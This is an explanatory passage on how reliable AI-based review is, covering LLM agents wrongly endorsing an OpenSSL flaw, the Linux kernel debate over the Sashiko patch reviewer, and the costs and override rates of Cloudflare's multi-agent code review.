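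The longest of the smaller cases comes from *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory. Its software went through 15 reviews before the researchers finalized it, and 12 of those reviews ended in "do not run". The reviewer reproduced the defects each time, which makes these rejections more credible than objections based on reading alone. But in two related studies, revisions made in response to review caused the analysis programs to stop producing some values that the reporting programs still needed, and the researchers had to correct this after finalizing the software. They now rehearse the reporting program before finalizing.

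### Case report: a vulnerability that did not exist

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used language-model agents to search for security flaws in widely used software. The work under review was a report of a flaw, so a false acceptance meant endorsing a flaw that didn't exist. One report was about OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. According to the report, an attacker could decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded.

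More than 80 agents took part, and Agarwal says they endorsed the report unanimously. Ten of them had the job of checking it. A separate session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart. The agents had all made the same mistaken assumption about what happens to an altered message, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

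After this, Agarwal required a practical test, but a test can also mislead. In later work on another encryption library, a test program seemed to confirm a flaw because it detected its own calculation instead of a leak from the library.

A unanimous rejection was also wrong in one case. Reviewers dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. An agent told to look for other ways to trigger it found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received a public vulnerability number. The campaign rejected about 79 percent of its roughly 171 candidates, but Agarwal did not measure how many of those rejections were mistaken.

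### Opinion: automated review of Linux patches

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, discussed the burden of false objections in spring 2026. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes a proposal by Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code. Morton wanted to require patch authors to respond when Sashiko, a reviewer based on a language model, commented on their patches (proposed changes). Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected.

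Morton and Stoakes disagreed partly about what to count. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60 percent on real bugs, and Stoakes replied that this was a rate per review, not per comment. If 100 reviews each contained three comments, and 60 of those reviews had exactly one correct comment while the rest had none, the rate would be 60 percent per review but only 20 percent per comment.

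Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the LWN article, says that Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in a test on patches that had later needed fixes. This is encouraging because human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. But the test used only defective patches, so it can't measure the false rejection rate.

iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, raised a further worry in the same discussion. Developers may act on convincing comments that are wrong. If a reviewer catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many, the code gets worse. This is an argument, not a measurement, and iabervon gives no count of bugs added this way. Replying to iabervon, Paf called the worry fair in the abstract but overblown, because Sashiko's confident claims had not been wrong in Paf's own experience.

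The comparison iabervon describes is also between repairs and damage, but with human authors instead of models. Morton's proposal could increase either. A duty to respond might make authors consider good objections more carefully, but an author in a hurry might find it easier to change correct code than to argue.

One developer, calvinowens (2026), wrote in *Neat* that Sashiko had found a real mistake but had also suggested confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me". calvinowens mentioned no resulting bug and often found rejecting false objections a useful exercise.

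pbonzini (2026) reported in *Everyone insane or what?* that most of the other developers they had talked to found the rate of false objections acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of pbonzini's own sets of patches. In May, Tso (2026) announced in *Re: Stop false review statements* that the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, would have Sashiko's reviews copied to their mailing list, after a trial in which only the patch author and the maintainer received them. That decision is better evidence than a first impression, but Tso gave no error rates.

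### Company account: review at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the largest deployment with published costs. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed code changes between 10 March and 9 April. Up to seven specialised agents examine each change, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate or doubtful objections before giving a verdict.

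Cloudflare set the verdict rules to favour approval. The system can still approve an otherwise clean change with a single warning, but it withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and it blocks the change if there is any critical problem. The amount of checking also depends on the stakes, so small edits get a cheaper review, while changes to security-related files always get the full set of agents.

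The average review cost $1.19, ranging from $0.20 for trivial changes to $1.68 for full reviews. Each change had 2.7 reviews on average because engineers submitted corrections, so the model cost per change was about $3.25. Preventing one defect that would have cost $1,000 therefore pays for reviewing about 300 changes, excluding the engineers' time.

Cloudflare gives no figure for defects that escaped review, so readers cannot calculate from its account whether the reviews were worth running. It reports that engineers forced an approval on 288 changes, or 0.6 percent. That percentage doesn't measure false rejections, because some engineers may have used the override for urgent fixes, and engineers could also resolve an objection by replying "won't fix" or by changing correct code to satisfy it.

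Without a comparison group, even a count of escaped defects would not show how well the review worked. A low count could mean that the reviewers caught most defects, or that the authors and existing tests had left few to catch. Abenhaïm's 30 clean sessions are ambiguous in the same way, since the program might already have worked after five of the 17 rounds. Records of a single loop also can't show how the same work would have turned out under a different threshold.

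A company could compare work done with and without review comments by choosing some low-risk changes at random, withholding the reviewer's comments on them, and counting the defects that users later report in both groups. Xu and Chen's follow-up study uses a less risky design to test a rule for skipping reviews. Every answer still gets a review, and the researchers record which reviews the rule would have skipped. They can then count the material findings the rule would have missed, but they can't tell whether acting on those findings would have made the work better. By 7 October they had eight usable observations since restarting, and had not yet looked at any results.
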